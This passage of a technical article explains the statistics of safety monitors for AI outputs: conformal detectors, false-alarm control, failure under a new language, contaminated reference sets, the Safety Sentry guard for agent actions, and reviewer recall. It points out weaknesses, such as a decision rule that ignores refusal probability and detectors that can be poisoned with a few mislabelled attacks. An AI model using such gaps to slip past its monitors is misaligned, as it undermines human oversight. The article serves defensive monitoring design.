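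A developer could limit the share of false alarms in the queue instead of the share of safe outputs flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one, at position j, that is no greater than αj/m, and flags the first j outputs. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, this procedure keeps the average share of false alarms at or below α.

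To flag 90 of the million outputs with α = 0.5, the procedure needs 90 p-values of at most 0.000045. With n held-out safe outputs, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so n must exceed 22,000. The detector must also rank enough unsafe outputs above nearly all safe ones, and with a weak detector the procedure would probably flag nothing. Any flagged output from outside the reference distribution counts as a correct detection, even if it is harmless text in a new language.

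### When a new language arrives

Suppose 20,000 of the million outputs are in a new language and are all safe. If the system flags them at the rates measured for Swahili, the day's queue is as follows.

| System | Flagged in the new language | Total reviews | Unsafe outputs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0 | 9,838 | 39 |
| Guard with perplexity | 2,180 | 12,022 | 43 |
| Guard with Mahalanobis distance | 19,680 | 29,524 | 45 |
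| The same, refitted with 20 examples | 1,520 | 11,364 | 45 |

Before refitting, 2% of the traffic makes up two thirds of the review queue, and the false positive rate over all safe outputs is 2.9% instead of 1%. The conformal guarantee no longer applies, because the new outputs are not exchangeable with held-out outputs in familiar languages. Compared with the guard alone, Mahalanobis distance finds six more unsafe outputs but requires 19,686 extra reviews. After refitting, it requires 1,526 extra reviews, or about 250 for each additional unsafe output.

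Raising the threshold without refitting would restore the guaranteed 1% false-alarm rate but could make the detector almost useless. The limit allows about 10,000 false alarms, and if outputs in the new language score above everything familiar, they could account for nearly all of these alarms. Hardly any unsafe outputs in familiar languages would then reach a reviewer.

Statisticians have extended conformal p-values to some kinds of distribution shift, as *ConfHit* (2026) notes. One approach gives more weight to held-out examples of a kind that has become more common. That helps if the share of Swahili text rises from 1% to 3%, but not if the held-out set contains no Swahili.

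A developer also needs to notice when the traffic changes. Fisher's method tests a day's outputs together by summing −2 log p over their p-values. But the p-values all depend on the same held-out set, so they are slightly correlated, and the small correlations add up. Bates and colleagues calculate that a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time when there are three times as many new outputs as held-out ones. With a million new outputs and 1,000 held-out ones, their formula gives a false alarm rate of about 48%, averaged over possible held-out sets. With any single held-out set, the test would raise an alarm on nearly every ordinary day or on almost none. Bates and colleagues also provide a correction.

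### Adding reviewed outputs to the reference sets

Reviewed outputs are useful for refitting a detector but should not be added directly to the set that determines the threshold. Suppose that set has 1,000 safe outputs, ten of them above the current threshold, and the developer adds 100 false alarms from the review queue. Then 110 of 1,100 outputs are above the old threshold. The new 1% threshold is near the 11th-highest score, which only about a tenth of the previous false alarms would exceed. This lowers the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.1%, but it also lowers recall.

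A random sample of recent traffic avoids this bias. Unlabelled traffic may include some unsafe outputs, but if one output in 10,000 is unsafe, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing any. After each refit, the developer has to recompute the threshold from outputs that the new fit didn't use.

More contamination mainly reduces detection, because outliers in the held-out set tend to have high scores, which raises the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured the effect on six image datasets, with outliers mixed into both the training data and the held-out data. The table shows results for a target false positive rate of 1%, with detection rates relative to those obtained when the outliers are left in.

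| Treatment of held-out data | False positive rate, 1% outliers | False positive rate, 5% outliers | Detection, 1% outliers | Detection, 5% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave outliers in | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delete the highest scores unchecked | 1.7% | 3.6% | 1.66 | 4.16 |
| Label the 50 highest, delete true outliers | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.79 |
| Remove every outlier | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.17 | 1.96 |

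Deleting suspicious examples without checking them finds more outliers only by exceeding the false-alarm limit, because it also removes unusual examples that belong in the set. Labelling 50 examples recovers most of the lost detection. Using the same labelling effort to build a clean set of 50 could not flag any outliers at this target, because the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.02.

If the unsafe outputs in the held-out set have low scores, they make the threshold slightly too low, so the detector flags slightly more safe outputs than intended. By a formula from Bashari and colleagues, if 5% of the held-out set is unsafe, a 1% false positive rate could rise to at most about 1.05%.

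Mislabelled examples in the set used to *fit* the detector could do more damage. If 20 examples can make a detector accept most Swahili conversations, 20 mislabelled attacks of one kind might make it accept most attacks of that kind. A second reviewer should check any cluster of unfamiliar outputs before the developer adds it to the safe set.

### Learning when to ask

An AI agent can ask its user for confirmation before it acts. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a guard model with 4 billion parameters to decide whether to execute an agent's next action, ask the user or refuse. The model takes as input the task, the agent's previous actions, the proposed action and sometimes a note about the user's preferences. For example, deleting a file might need confirmation for a cautious user but not for someone who has already approved routine deletions.

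The training data came from agents using real software for team chat, health records, customer support and other office work, together with examples from existing benchmarks. Two language models labelled each action, and the researchers settled disagreements.

The guard gives probabilities p_E, p_A and p_R to execute, ask and refuse. It refuses if p_R is the largest. Otherwise it executes the action if

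p_E / (p_E + p_A) ≥ τ

and asks if not. Raising τ produces more questions. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ratio is 0.625, so the guard asks when τ is 0.68 and executes when τ is 0.6. But the ratio ignores p_R. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.11 and 0.44, the ratio is 0.80 and the guard executes the action, despite a 44% probability that it should refuse.

| Test | Accuracy | Unnecessary questions | Missed questions | Unsafe actions refused |
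|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar services | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
| Unfamiliar email service | 85.4% | 16.5% | 7.7% | 93.5% |

"Unnecessary questions" is the share of actions labelled "execute" on which the guard asked, and "missed questions" is the share of actions labelled "ask" that it executed. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 72.7% accuracy on the familiar services. It had no training on the researchers' labelling scheme, which probably explains part of the gap with Safety Sentry. On the email service it reached 80.8%, much closer to Safety Sentry's accuracy.

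Safety Sentry refused unsafe actions just as reliably on the unfamiliar service, but its rate of unnecessary questions more than tripled. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 980 should go ahead and 20 deserve a question. At the rates for familiar services, the user gets about 49 unnecessary questions and at most 19 useful ones. At the rates for the unfamiliar service, the user gets about 162 unnecessary questions and at most 18 useful ones. If nine in ten questions are unnecessary, users may start approving everything.

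### How reliable the reviewers are

Chen, Hu and Wang cite research from 1997 and 2012 on *alarm fatigue*, which means paying less attention to alarms because most are false, and *automation bias*, which means trusting an automated system's suggestion too readily. They did not measure either effect in their own users. The detector studies by Feng and colleagues and by Ganguly and colleagues also did not measure how accurately people judge flagged outputs.

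Even small error rates matter in a queue of 10,044. If reviewers miss 30% of the 45 unsafe outputs in the queue, they catch about 31, so the system stops about 31 of the day's 100 unsafe outputs. If they also block 1% of the safe outputs in the queue, they block about 100, roughly three times the number of unsafe outputs they catch.

A developer can measure reviewers' recall by planting known unsafe outputs in the queue. If reviewers find 80 out of 100, their recall on such outputs is probably between 71% and 87%. The planted outputs should include unfamiliar kinds of harm and languages that the reviewers don't read well, or the estimate will be too optimistic for those cases. The test should also run at the normal workload, because reviewers who see 100 outputs a day may be more careful than those who see 500.
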